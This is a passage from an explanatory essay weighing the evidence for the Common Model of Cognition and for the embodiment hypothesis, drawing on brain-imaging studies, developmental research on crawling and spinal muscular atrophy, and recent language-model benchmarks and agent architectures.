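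In one example, a robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator and closes the door after each item. When its instructor tells it to do better, it recalls the episode, notices that it keeps reopening a door it has just closed, and learns to leave the door open while items remain.

The third addition matters most here, because a system that plans by prediction has to represent situations that have not happened. The original model was designed mainly for routine behaviour and had no specific means of representing such situations. The five-part version that researchers have compared with brain scans therefore has no component corresponding to the world model in LeCun's design.

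### What dynamic causal modelling estimates

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve activity by several seconds. Two regions that rise and fall together may be influencing each other, or a third region may be driving both. Dynamic causal modelling is a statistical method for estimating which regions influence which. *Dynamic causal modelling in probabilistic programming languages* (2025) calls this influence "effective connectivity". In its simplest form, the method uses the equation

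dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y lists the activity of each region, and x lists events in the experiment, such as a picture appearing. C records how strongly each event affects each region, and A records how strongly each region affects the others. If a proposed wiring diagram has no link between two regions, the corresponding number in A is zero.

A simple model might have two regions, perception (p) and working memory (w), with dp/dt = x − p and dw/dt = 0.5p − w. When a picture appears, x becomes 1, p rises towards 1 and w follows more slowly towards 0.5. Without the 0.5p term that links the regions, w would stay at zero. Software converts the predicted activity into a delayed blood signal, compares it with the scan and adjusts the model's numbers until it finds the best fit it can. Researchers repeat this for several diagrams and compare their scores, which include a penalty for complexity because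 extra links nearly always improve the fit.

The method identifies which of the diagrams the researchers tried best explains the timing of the signals. It is causal only within the model, because nobody switches off a brain region to see what happens.

### The study of 200 people

*Empirical Evidence from Neuroimaging Data for a Standard Model of the Mind* (Stocco, Laird and colleagues, 2018) reported an early test that compared the Common Model with two alternatives on four tasks. The main study, *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data* (Stocco, Sibert and colleagues, 2021), used scans of 200 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain images. The participants did tasks covering seven areas: working memory, emotion recognition, decision-making, reasoning by analogy, language, arithmetic and social inference. In the social task, they watched moving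 shapes and judged whether the shapes were interacting.

For each person and task, the team found an active spot in each of the five regions and extracted its signal. They then fitted seven models of how the regions connect, the Common Model and six rivals, to the same signals. Three of the rivals were hierarchies, in which activity passes one way from perception through the memories to action, with procedural memory at a different point in each. The other three were hubs, in which one kind of memory exchanges signals with every other region and the other regions are not linked to each other.

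The Common Model did better than the alternatives on every task and on all tasks combined. Stocco and colleagues say that it "vastly outperforms" them and conclude that brains use architectural principles that could also be useful in AI.

The range of tasks is impressive, since a diagram tailored to language should fit data from gambling or arithmetic poorly. But one of the rival diagrams, a hub centred on working memory, differed from the Common Model only in lacking a link from perception to action. The Common Model's better fit shows that this link helps, but it cannot show whether working memory belongs at the centre, because it is at the centre of both diagrams. The comparisons with hubs centred on other memories are better evidence on that point.

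### Resting brains and a search without a preferred diagram

A common organisation should also be visible when people are at rest. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022) tested this in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, using 28 minutes of scans from each of 168 people who lay looking at a cross. Because there were no pictures or questions to serve as x, the team used eight slow waves with periods from 12.5 to 100 seconds, which imitate the fluctuations of a resting brain. They let every wave affect every region, which was fair because it gave the waves the best chance of explaining the signals without any links.

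The Common Model again outperformed each rival, with odds in its favour, known as a Bayes factor, of more than 10²⁵⁰ to 1. The figure is so large because it multiplies the evidence across people. If all 168 people contributed equally, odds of about 31 to 1 from each would be enough to produce it. That is strong evidence, but the calculation assumes that everyone has the same architecture, and a minority with very lopsided results could produce much of the total.

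A second analysis, which allowed the best diagram to differ between people, gave a 96.4% probability that the Common Model was the most common one. This still favours the model, but with far less certainty than the first figure suggests. Link strengths at rest also resembled those during tasks, with an average correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.84 between tasks.

Both studies could choose only from the diagrams their authors supplied. Hake, Sibert and Stocco tried to remove this restriction in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data* by working upwards from the scans. They used Granger causality, a method from economics that compares two predictions of a region's activity:

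y(t) = β₀ + β₁ y(t − 1)

y(t) = β₀ + β₁ y(t − 1) + β₂ x(t − 1)

The method compares two predictions of the activity in a region, y. The first uses only y's own past activity, and the second adds the past activity of another region, x. If the second is significantly better, the method draws a link from x to y. Hake and colleagues tested all 25 possible links among the five regions in six of the Connectome recordings and combined the results. The combined network matched the Common Model on 22 of the 25. It also contained links from perception and action to long-term memory that are not in the Common Model. These would make sense if the brain stores what it has just seen and done for later use.

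The agreement is closer than chance would produce, but five of the 25 are links from a region to itself, which almost any model would include. The hub centred on working memory lacks only one of the Common Model's links, so its score must have been 21. Hake and colleagues also found considerable differences between the networks for separate tasks, which averaging hides. The method also depends on timing that functional MRI records poorly. The blood response can be a second or more slower in one region than another, enough to reverse the apparent direction of a link. Stephen Smith and colleagues found in 2011 that methods based on time delays between regions did badly on simulated scans.

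This study used the same people and the same five regions as the 2021 one, so it is a different analysis rather than an independent replication.

### How well the winning model fits

A model can beat six rivals and still explain little of what the brain is doing. Steffen and Sibert (2025) looked into this in *Less Than the Sum of its Parts*, using 100 people's scans from the social task. They first confirmed that the Common Model beat the same six rivals. Then they compared its prediction for each region with a flat line at the region's average activity:

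| Region | People for whom the model beat the flat line, out of 100 | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 94 | 18% |
| Working memory | 54 | 7% |
| Action | 45 | 5% |
| Procedural memory | 9 | 0.6% |
| Long-term memory | 5 | 1.5% |

Only two people had a better-than-flat prediction in all five regions, and four had none in any region. With a conventional 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five successes in 100, which is the number found for long-term memory. By this measure, the rival models did about as well as the Common Model, and two did slightly better.

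Steffen and Sibert do not think this invalidates the earlier results. The basal ganglia are small, deep and hard to scan, and a region may be essential to a task yet equally active in all its conditions, which leaves the method nothing to fit. The goal was also never a perfect fit. Still, if the signals from two of the five regions carry almost no information, the comparison depends mostly on perception, working memory and action, and the scans provide little evidence about long-term and procedural memory. The separation of those two memories is one of the model's more distinctive features. Steffen and Sibert also warn that poor signals might favour a diagram with more links, despite the penalty for complexity. They suggest comparing the Common Model with randomly wired diagrams that have the same number of links. If those did equally well, the results would not support the model's particular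 wiring.

Disease offers a more demanding test, because a good model should predict what happens when one component is damaged. Parkinson's disease deprives the basal ganglia of dopamine. Wapstra and colleagues scanned 70 patients and 41 healthy people at rest, and compared two versions of the Common Model. In one, the basal ganglia send signals directly to the prefrontal cortex. In the other, they act as a gate, controlling how strongly signals from perception and long-term memory reach it. The gating version fitted the data better. The team had predicted that the gate's effect would be weaker in patients than in healthy people, but the estimates were higher. Most of the patients were on medication that restores dopamine's effects, so this result may reflect the drugs more than the disease.

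Older evidence from brain damage better supports separating the two kinds of memory. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of events, but over three days he became much better at tracing a star while seeing it only in a mirror, even though he didn't remember practising. The operation was in effect an ablation, and it impaired one kind of learning much more than the other.

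### Cisek's objection to the five boxes

All seven diagrams in these studies contain the same five boxes and differ only in the arrows between them. The comparison therefore assumes that brains are divided into perception, memory and action.

Paul Cisek, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, thinks they are not. In *Resynthesizing Behavior Through Phylogenetic Refinement* (2019), he argues that psychology inherited these categories from philosophy, long before anyone knew how nervous systems had evolved. The earliest nervous systems used feedback to control behaviour. A hungry animal moves, its movement changes what it senses, and it stops when it reaches food. Evolution usually splits and specialises existing circuits rather than adding finished new modules, so Cisek expects modern brains to be divided by kinds of activity, such as looking, reaching and escaping. Each circuit would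 do some of the sensing, choosing and control of movement.

Recordings from monkeys support part of this. In an experiment that Cisek and John Kalaska published in 2005, a monkey saw two places it might have to reach for and only later learned which was correct. Before it knew, cells in an area that prepares movements were active for both reaches. Once it knew, activity for the wrong reach died away. If the brain finished thinking before it began planning movements, that area should have had nothing to prepare until the choice was made.

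This evidence is strongest for choices between actions that are immediately available. A person comparing mortgages has no reaching movement to prepare, and Kirsh made a similar point against Brooks's robots. Defenders of the Common Model can also reply that its components are functions, which may be spread over many circuits. This is reasonable, but it weakens the imaging tests, which depend on assigning each function to a particular region.

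If Cisek is right, brains and robots may still share principles, but not the ones in the Common Model. His account is closer to Brooks's robots and to AICON.

### Whole-brain accounts of human intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern "general intelligence", or g. Stocco and colleagues point out that they use the term differently. The Common Model describes an organisation that all healthy people are supposed to share, so it does not explain why some score higher than others.

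Studies of those differences have moved away from single brain regions. Julien Dubois and colleagues (2018) used connections across the whole resting brain to predict g in 884 people from the Connectome Project, and accounted for about 20% of the variation. In *The Network Architecture of General Intelligence in the Human Connectome*, Ramsey Wilcox and colleagues (2026) studied 831 people from the same project. They found that higher g was associated with connections in many networks, including weak long-distance ones, and with regions well placed to coordinate the others.

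These results fit Newell's view that intelligence depends on how the parts work together. They also suggest that five regions are too few. In the 2021 study, each region was a sphere with a radius of 8 millimetres, and the five together make up less than 1% of the brain. Sibert and colleagues acknowledge that their version, which used larger regions, leaves out the brain's attention networks. Adding more regions is difficult, and *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying Generative Methods* concludes that an expanded Common Model will require methods other than dynamic causal modelling.

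But differences between people may not reveal what makes anyone intelligent. A car needs wheels to move, but wheels don't explain why some cars are faster than others, because every car has them. The Common Model could similarly describe parts of the mind that intelligence requires and everyone has. Also, the findings about g are correlations, and they leave most of the variation unexplained.

### What the match means for machines

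The imaging results give the shared-principles claim limited support. They suggest that a central working memory connected to more specialised parts describes human brain activity better than a one-way chain does. They have little bearing on world models or layered planning, the principles that robots and vehicles illustrate best, because neither appears in the diagrams.

The match is also less surprising than a match between brains and robots would be, because the designers of Soar and ACT-R drew on decades of psychology and aimed for some resemblance to the brain. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom also co-wrote the 2021 study, and Stocco or Sibert is an author of every imaging test of the model described here. Their methods are open to inspection, and Sibert helped to expose the poor fit in some regions, but tests by researchers with no stake in the model would be more convincing. A stronger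 test would be whether the wiring of a driving system designed without reference to psychology also beats random diagrams.

Even a perfect match would leave an engineer with most of the work to do. Five regions can have 20 one-way links between them, which allows about a million diagrams, and 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out the right one. Those answers do not specify how a region recognises a face, what a memory contains or how a skill improves with practice.

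Attempts to build from the diagram show how much is missing. In *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition*, Ororbia and Kelly (2021) chose a kind of neural network for each component, but they had only planned to test the complete system. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) used the model as a guide for translating three small ACT-R and Soar programs by hand into a form that software can check for errors. One of the programs models eating when hungry and drinking when thirsty. The translations left out the architectures' learning mechanisms.

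Robots running Soar and ACT-R have the model's main components, but their engineers still had to write separate rules for different tasks. Although the Common Model may describe something human minds share, having its components has not been enough to make a machine generally intelligent.

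## Studies of movement and mental development

Some developmental psychologists think human minds need a body in order to develop, a question that scans of adult brains cannot settle. In *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, Smith and Gasser (2005) state the "embodiment hypothesis" that intelligence emerges as an agent senses, moves and interacts with its environment. They argue that starting as a baby in a physical, social and linguistic world is crucial to humans' flexible intelligence, and they draw lessons from babies for builders of intelligent machines.

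The necessity claim is stronger because it rules out every other route to intelligence. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes between an experience that produces an ability that would never have appeared without it and one that only speeds up an ability that would have developed anyway. A baby who crawls early and then does well on a test could be an example of either.

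A decisive experiment would raise a child who could neither sense nor act, which would be unethical. Researchers have instead studied cases where part of the loop between sensing and acting is missing. They have carried young animals around so that the animals' own steps had no effect, compared babies of the same age who could and couldn't crawl, and tested people who have had little movement since infancy. The last group matters most for the claim that intelligence requires this loop, because one person who became broadly intelligent without some part of it would show that the part is not necessary.

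### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment with ten pairs of kittens that had spent their early weeks mostly in the dark. They put each pair on a small carousel inside a striped drum. One kitten wore a harness and turned the carousel by walking. The other rode in a box on the opposite side, so it moved whenever its partner did. It saw much the same stripes, but its own steps had no effect on what it saw.

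Held and Hein then tested both groups of kittens. The walkers stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a drop covered with glass. The riders failed all three tests. Both groups had seen about the same amount, so the riders probably failed because nothing they saw had depended on what they did.

This is good evidence that animals learn to guide movement by sight partly through moving. It has little bearing on general intelligence, because Held and Hein did not test whether the riders could remember, plan or solve problems. The damage was also temporary, as the riders they retested behaved normally after two days of running about in a lit room.

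### Crawling and the hidden toy

Babies provide a natural version of this experiment, because some begin to crawl months before others. Joseph Campos and his colleagues used a test in which a researcher hides a toy several times in one place, A, and then in another, B, while the baby watches. Babies of eight or nine months often keep searching at A.

Rosanne Kermoian and Campos gave this test to babies who were all eight and a half months old. After a three-second delay, 76% of those who had been crawling or using a wheeled walker for at least nine weeks searched at B, compared with 13% of those who couldn't yet move about. A baby choosing at random would be right half the time, so many of the babies who couldn't move about were probably returning to the old hiding place.

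Babies who crawled on their bellies did no better than babies who couldn't crawl at all, even after several weeks of practice. Kermoian and Campos suggested that belly crawling takes so much effort that a baby has little attention left for its surroundings. If so, crawling helps because of what it lets babies notice, and the exercise itself adds little.

Bennett Bertenthal and Dina Bai found a similar pattern when they hid a toy under one of two cups and then moved the baby to the other side of the table. On the first trial, 72% of hands-and-knees crawlers found the toy, compared with 30% of belly crawlers and 25% of babies who couldn't crawl. When the researchers turned the table instead, the groups did about equally well. Crawling seems to have helped babies allow for changes in their own position, which they have to do whenever they crawl.

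Evidence from late crawlers partly answers the objection that early crawlers may simply have faster-developing brains. Campos and colleagues followed seven babies with spina bifida, a spinal condition that delays crawling. The babies began to move about at between 8.5 and 13.5 months, and found a hidden toy on 14% of trials before they could crawl and 64% afterwards. But seven babies is a very small sample, and a late spurt of brain development could still have brought on both crawling and better searching. Experience also seems to take time to have an effect. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* describes a study of babies aged seven and a half months in which those with less than four weeks of moving about did no better than those with none.

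Audun Dahl, Campos and colleagues dealt with this problem by random assignment. They let some babies who couldn't crawl drive a small motorised cart by pulling a joystick, and gave others no such practice. They then lowered each baby over the shallow and deep sides of a visual cliff. The drivers' heart rates differed more between the two sides, a sign that they had become wary of the drop. The drivers had also become more sensitive to the way surfaces stream past at the edge of vision during movement, and this sensitivity accounted for their wariness.

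That is strong evidence that self-movement can cause a psychological change. It also shows that the movement doesn't have to come from the babies' own limbs, since a motor moved the cart. Some babies without practice on the cart showed the same sensitivity and wariness, so both must be able to develop in other ways. Anderson and colleagues accept that self-movement may not be strictly necessary for the changes they describe, and that nobody had yet shown by experiment that it improves the search for hidden toys.

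### Early motor skill and later test scores

Babies who crawl late may soon catch up, and long-term studies suggest that any lasting difference is small. Graham Murray and colleagues (2007) studied people born in Britain in 1946 and found that IQ at age eight was about half a point higher for each month earlier that a child stood. By that estimate, a child who stood three months early would score 1.5 points higher, which is a tenth of a standard deviation (15 points).

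Marc Bornstein and colleagues (2013) followed 374 children from age five months to 14 years. Babies who were physically more mature and explored more actively tended to do better at school as teenagers. The study combined motor maturity with exploration, so its results can't show how strongly each was linked to school performance on its own.

Neither result shows that movement caused the later scores. A premature birth, an illness or a genetic difference can slow both walking and thinking, and researchers can adjust only for the causes they have measured.

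Part of the benefit of movement may also come from other people. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which Karasik and colleagues observed 50 babies at 11 and 13 months. Babies who could walk were more likely than crawlers to reach distant objects, carry them and bring them to their mothers. A mother who names the object is teaching her child a word, but a child who cannot walk could learn the same word if the mother brought the object over.

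### Children who have hardly moved

Spinal muscular atrophy destroys the nerve cells that control muscles but leaves the senses intact. In type 1, the severe form, weakness begins in the first six months, and without treatment children never sit unaided. If intelligence required much bodily movement, these children should have serious difficulty reasoning.

In *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function* (2021), Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues examined the records of 22 untreated children with type 1, aged 3 to 11. The children had taken Raven's matrices, a test in which the child picks the one of six pieces that completes a pattern. An examiner pointed to each piece in turn, and the child signalled yes or no, in some cases with only an eyebrow or the eyes.

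The children's median IQ was 120, and none scored below 100, the population average. The two oldest scored 3 and 4 out of 64 on a scale of motor ability, and each had an IQ of 110. Across the group, motor ability correlated at 0.83 with the quality of speech but only 0.02 with IQ. Thirteen children also took a test of grammar comprehension, and their median score was exactly average for their age.

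The exact figures are uncertain. With only 22 children, the true correlation between movement and IQ could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4. The team drew them from 74 patients, leaving out children who were medically unstable or had no clear way to signal yes and no. There was no control group, and an examiner who knows the right answer might misread faint eye movements. But these problems would have to be very large for a group with serious cognitive impairments to have no score below average.

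An older and larger study supports this. Von Gontard and colleagues (2002) tested 96 children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy types 1 to 3 and found a mean IQ of 109.6 on Raven's matrices, according to *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026). The adolescents did better on verbal tests than healthy peers, perhaps because they had put more effort into schoolwork and conversation. Only 18 of the 96 had type 1, and many of the most severely affected patients had died before the study.

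Children with type 2 allow a closer comparison with the crawling research because they can sit and reach but do not walk. Polido, Miranda and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, review several small studies by Rivière and Lécuyer. In one, 12 two-year-olds with type 2 watched a researcher hide a toy under one of three cups and turn the table half a circle. The children found the toy as well as healthy children did. This is consistent with the crawling research, since Bai and Bertenthal had found that crawling made no difference when the table turned. Moving the child instead of the table would therefore have been a better test.

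In another of these studies, 14 children with type 2 were better than healthy children at finding a toy that a researcher had moved out of sight. Rivière and Lécuyer thought the healthy children reached too impulsively. The children with type 2 had learned to keep track of hidden objects by about age two, so limited movement had not prevented this learning, though it may have delayed it.

Some results are much less encouraging. Polido's group had earlier used an eye tracker to compare 12 children with type 1 and 12 healthy children on matching pictures, colours, letters and numbers. The children with type 1 were slower and less accurate on three of the four tasks, although some may have found the equipment unfamiliar. Drugs introduced since 2016 now keep many more children with type 1 alive, and these children's scores vary widely. Gnazzo and colleagues describe a group of 20 treated children,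 of whom 11 scored below 85 and three above 115.

Gnazzo and colleagues give three possible reasons for low scores. The missing protein may affect the brain as well as the spinal cord, many tests require children to speak or handle objects, and the children have had less chance to explore. Only the last would support the embodiment hypothesis. Treatment generally improves movement, so if immobility were the main cause, treated children should do better than Zappa's untreated ones. This comparison is rough because the groups took different tests and the drugs have saved children who would once have died too young to be tested.

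### People born without arms

A narrower version of the hypothesis is that people recognise each other's actions by silently imitating them in the parts of the brain that control movement. Someone who sees a person play the guitar, for example, would use the parts that control the arms. People born without arms cannot do this, so they should find such actions hard to recognise.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested eight people born without arms or with severely shortened ones, and 27 people with typical arms. In one experiment, participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as cutting with scissors. They saw each clip in 14 versions of increasing length and had to name the action as early as they could. In another experiment, they saw actions only as 12 moving dots marking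 an actor's head and joints, then saw the arm actions again in ordinary video.

| Test | Born without typical arms | Typical arms |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the clip needed to name a mimed action (lower is better) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Arm actions shown as dots, correct out of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Leg actions shown as dots, correct out of 20 | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions in ordinary video, correct out of 20 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

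The first three rows show medians and the last shows means. The two rows for dots exclude one participant who also lacked legs and who did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action.

People with and without typical arms both needed less than a second of normal video to recognise a mimed action. When the video showed only dots, people without typical arms had trouble specifically with arm actions. In 2016, Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded from five of the same people that vision alone could be enough even for such poor images, but they changed their minds after testing more participants. They now think that silent imitation helps when an action is hard to see, perhaps by keeping the movement in memory for longer. The sample is still small, and individuals varied a good deal.

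Studies of other abilities have also found people who perform well without being able to make the relevant movements. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a person born without arms who could tell pictures of left hands from right hands as quickly and accurately as other people. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people whose faces have been immobile since birth recognise expressions efficiently. They may have compensated by developing unusually good visual skills, which would still be another route to the same ability.

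### What these people could still do

Defenders of the embodiment hypothesis can reply that all of these people had bodies and experience of the world. Someone without arms has spent a lifetime watching other people use theirs. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) argues that such cases show that people can understand actions they cannot perform, but cannot show that people can do without sensory experience altogether.

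Ostarek and Bottini suggest looking at ideas that depend on a single sense, such as colour. People blind from birth judge the meanings of words such as "sparkle" and "glimmer" much as sighted people do, but in one study they did not know the usual colours of animals. Lacking a sense can therefore leave a gap in a person's knowledge without reducing their general ability to reason. Blind people still have their other senses, so these findings do not show what would happen to someone with none.

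The children with spinal muscular atrophy also did more than their motor scores suggest. Fifteen of the 22 in Zappa's study drove powered wheelchairs, using a small joystick or a light switch, and all but one regularly went to school or kindergarten. They could also answer questions and get other people to do things for them.

Another reply is that a child who cannot move inherits a brain that evolved in animals that could, and it may come with much of the structure that other children use when they explore. Studies of individuals cannot rule this out. But the claim that movement is necessary then applies to the child's ancestors, and it remains open whether a machine could get the same structure from its designers or its training data.

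An experiment by Nigel Foreman and colleagues (1990) gives the best clue to which part of acting matters. Children aged four to six learned where objects were in a large room and then tried to find them. Some walked around freely, and some walked where an adult led them. Others sat in a wheelchair and either told the adult where to push it or went wherever the adult chose. The children who chose the route did better than those who didn't, whether they walked or rode.

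This fits the results with belly crawlers and with babies in motorised carts. The psychologist Richard Walk proposed that movement helps mainly by directing attention, and a child who decides where to go next has a reason to notice where things are. There is good evidence that this kind of control helps with judging drops and finding one's way, and reasonable evidence that it helps with searching for hidden objects. Experience of moving a particular limb also helps people recognise its movements when they are hard to see. For grammar and abstract patterns, Zappa's results suggest that very little movement is enough.

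The studies are compatible with a version of the necessity claim that counts software agents as acting, because choosing what to sense next does not require arms or legs. The children with spinal muscular atrophy are strong evidence against the claim if acting means moving one's own body extensively. These methods cannot test a person with no way of acting at all, because taking an intelligence test requires at least a way to signal yes or no.

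## The comparison with AI systems trained mainly on text

Engineers first train language models to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of writing. The models are therefore a natural experiment in how far a system can get when it learns mostly from text and has no body. They come close to the case of a person who has never sensed or acted, whose intelligence nobody can test.

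The comparison is imperfect because current models also learn from images, and developers train them further by having them write programs, browse websites and solve problems whose answers a computer can check. A model that runs a program and reads the error message is acting in a digital world, even though it has no body.

### Broad ability without a body

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. When it came out in early 2025, the best model answered 8% correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with software tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In pre-release testing, the same underlying model designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

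On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors. Alpöge worked with the model, so the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone.

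Mathematics is also the subject in which a body should matter least. The breadth of these results, which include physics, electronics and the many subjects in the exam, is stronger evidence against the necessity claim.

### Where seeing lags behind reasoning

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for failures on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if one of their trial models got it wrong at least once and at least three of four people got it right. They then wrote three close variants of each, for a total of 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and put every question to 18 models six times.

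The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. On this score the same five models averaged 85.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 93.4% on single tries to 73.7%. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the strict score would be

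0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The best models do better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions, which they get wrong again and again.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in 23%. The 73% figure partly reflects the exam, since 58% of the questions include a picture. But people and models also found different things hard. People were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and following symbolic rules (76%), while the models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and rules. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories can be compared, not the scores.

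The weakness on the vision questions is shrinking fast. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a strict score of 74%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, scored 90%. Claude Fable's score doubled from 31% to 62% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. A defender of the necessity claim might expect this weakness in a system that learned about the world by reading. But if the errors came from lacking a body, they should have persisted, because the newer versions have no body either.

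Other tests of vision have mixed results. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions about images that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws floor plans of 50 flats from about 20 photographs of each. Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human score of 0.586, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google adapted for robots, ranks near the bottom, though it is also older.

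### The symbol grounding argument

High scores do not show whether a language model understands what it writes. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols in a computer could mean anything, a question he called the symbol grounding problem. The Blog of the APA (2025) retells his example of someone trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word leads only to more unfamiliar words. Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect directly to things in the world through the senses. "Red", for example, would get its meaning from seeing red.

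In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers describes critics who argue that language models do not genuinely think because they have no senses and genuine thought requires them. Chalmers rejects the claim that thought requires senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never sensed anything and has no mental images, but judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers argues that we should accept it as possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out.

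Chalmers then considers theories that might rule it out. Some hold that concepts are built from sensory experience, and others that thinking depends on the environment, the body or movement. He finds each theory plausible for some thoughts but poorly supported as a claim about all thought. "Red" may depend on vision, but it is much harder to argue that "two" does.

Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would have serious limits, since it could not fully grasp "loud" or "painful" or think about a particular person. But a being that could also read and write could think about a particular person, such as Barack Obama, after reading about him, because the name in the text traces back to him through a chain of other people. Most people can think about Julius Caesar only because of the same kind of chain.

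This is a good reply to the claim that ungrounded thought is impossible in principle, but a weaker one to the necessity claim, which concerns how a system becomes intelligent. Imagining a pure thinker does not show that anyone could build or raise one, and Chalmers thinks a human born without any senses would very probably never learn to think.

Most definitions of general intelligence are based on performance, so grounding affects them only if an ungrounded system fails at something. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted that a system trained only on text "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it could not connect words to the world. The mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* are not clear examples of this failure, because the models that miscounted mugs were given the picture.

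### Text as a record of other people's experience

A better objection is that language models learned indirectly from people's physical experience. Their training text records what billions of people learned by seeing, touching and moving, such as that stoves are hot. A model trained on it therefore does not show that intelligence can develop without that experience. Chalmers agrees that language models have an indirect kind of sensory grounding.

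Text seems to preserve a surprising amount of this experience. Chalmers cites research by Ellie Pavlick and others that found that models trained only on text arrange colours and spatial directions in nearly the same pattern as models also trained on images. A text-only model can place orange between red and yellow without having seen any of these colours. OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4 with and without training on images, and they scored similarly on law exams and other standardised tests. Chalmers predicts that the remaining difference on written tasks would disappear if engineers gave a powerful text-only model a written description of everything in the images.

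The objection is sound, but it changes the necessity claim, which becomes that somebody must have had a body. This is close to the reply that children who can barely move inherit brains from ancestors who could move. The revised claim gives an engineer no reason to build a robot, because the written record already exists. A real test would need a system that became broadly intelligent from material with no human experience in it. Programs that learn games by playing themselves learn from such material, but their abilities are narrow.

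If acting means moving a physical body, language models make it very hard to argue that general intelligence requires acting, under any definition that leaves out physical skill. They do not quite refute the claim, because that would take a single system that meets all of such a definition. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing new long-term memories under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. But that is a gap in the architecture, and there is no obvious reason why adding a physical body would fix it.

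If acting includes using a computer, the claim is more plausible. A model can write a proof in Lean, run the checker, read the errors and try again, and developers use this kind of practice in training. It is still an open question how much of the models' general ability comes from such practice rather than from training on text.

### Agents built around a language model

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, and it keeps no record of a conversation after it ends. To make an agent, developers surround the model with software that stores information, runs tools and feeds the results back to the model. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) describes such an agent as a cognitive architecture with the language model at its centre.

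Their comparison starts with the if-then rules in Soar and ACT-R. A rule says that if the pot is boiling over, turn down the heat. A language model instead gives a probability for each possible continuation of a text:

P(continuation | text so far)

After a description of the pot, "turn down the heat" might have a probability of 0.8 and "take off the lid" 0.1. The model therefore does the work of a very large set of rules that nobody had to write, though nobody can list them either. The software around it has counterparts in the older systems too:

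| Function | In a language model agent | In older systems |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Text in the prompt, sometimes with a scratchpad | The store for the current situation and goals in Soar and ACT-R |
| Long-term memory | A searchable database of facts and past episodes | The long-term stores in the Common Model |
| Procedural memory | The network's weights and the agent's program code | If-then rules |
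| Planning | Propose actions, evaluate them, select one and execute it | The cycle of proposing, predicting and scoring in 4D/RCS |
| Tool use | Calls to a search engine, a calculator or a robot | PLANEX calling Shakey's movement routines |
| Feedback loop | The result of each action goes into the next prompt | PLANEX comparing the world with the rest of the plan |

According to *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), the scheme covers a wide range of existing agents. Sumers and colleagues took its categories from earlier research on cognitive architectures, so its vocabulary matches that research by design. The agents themselves are better evidence, because many developers added memory and tools to fix practical problems, such as models forgetting earlier work or making arithmetic mistakes.

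This gives some support to the shared-principles claim, but most of the matching parts come from theories of human reasoning. The table has no counterpart to the lower layers of 4D/RCS, which correct a vehicle's movement many times a second. The categories, like Sifakis's, are also broad, and almost any program that completes long tasks would need somewhere to store its progress.

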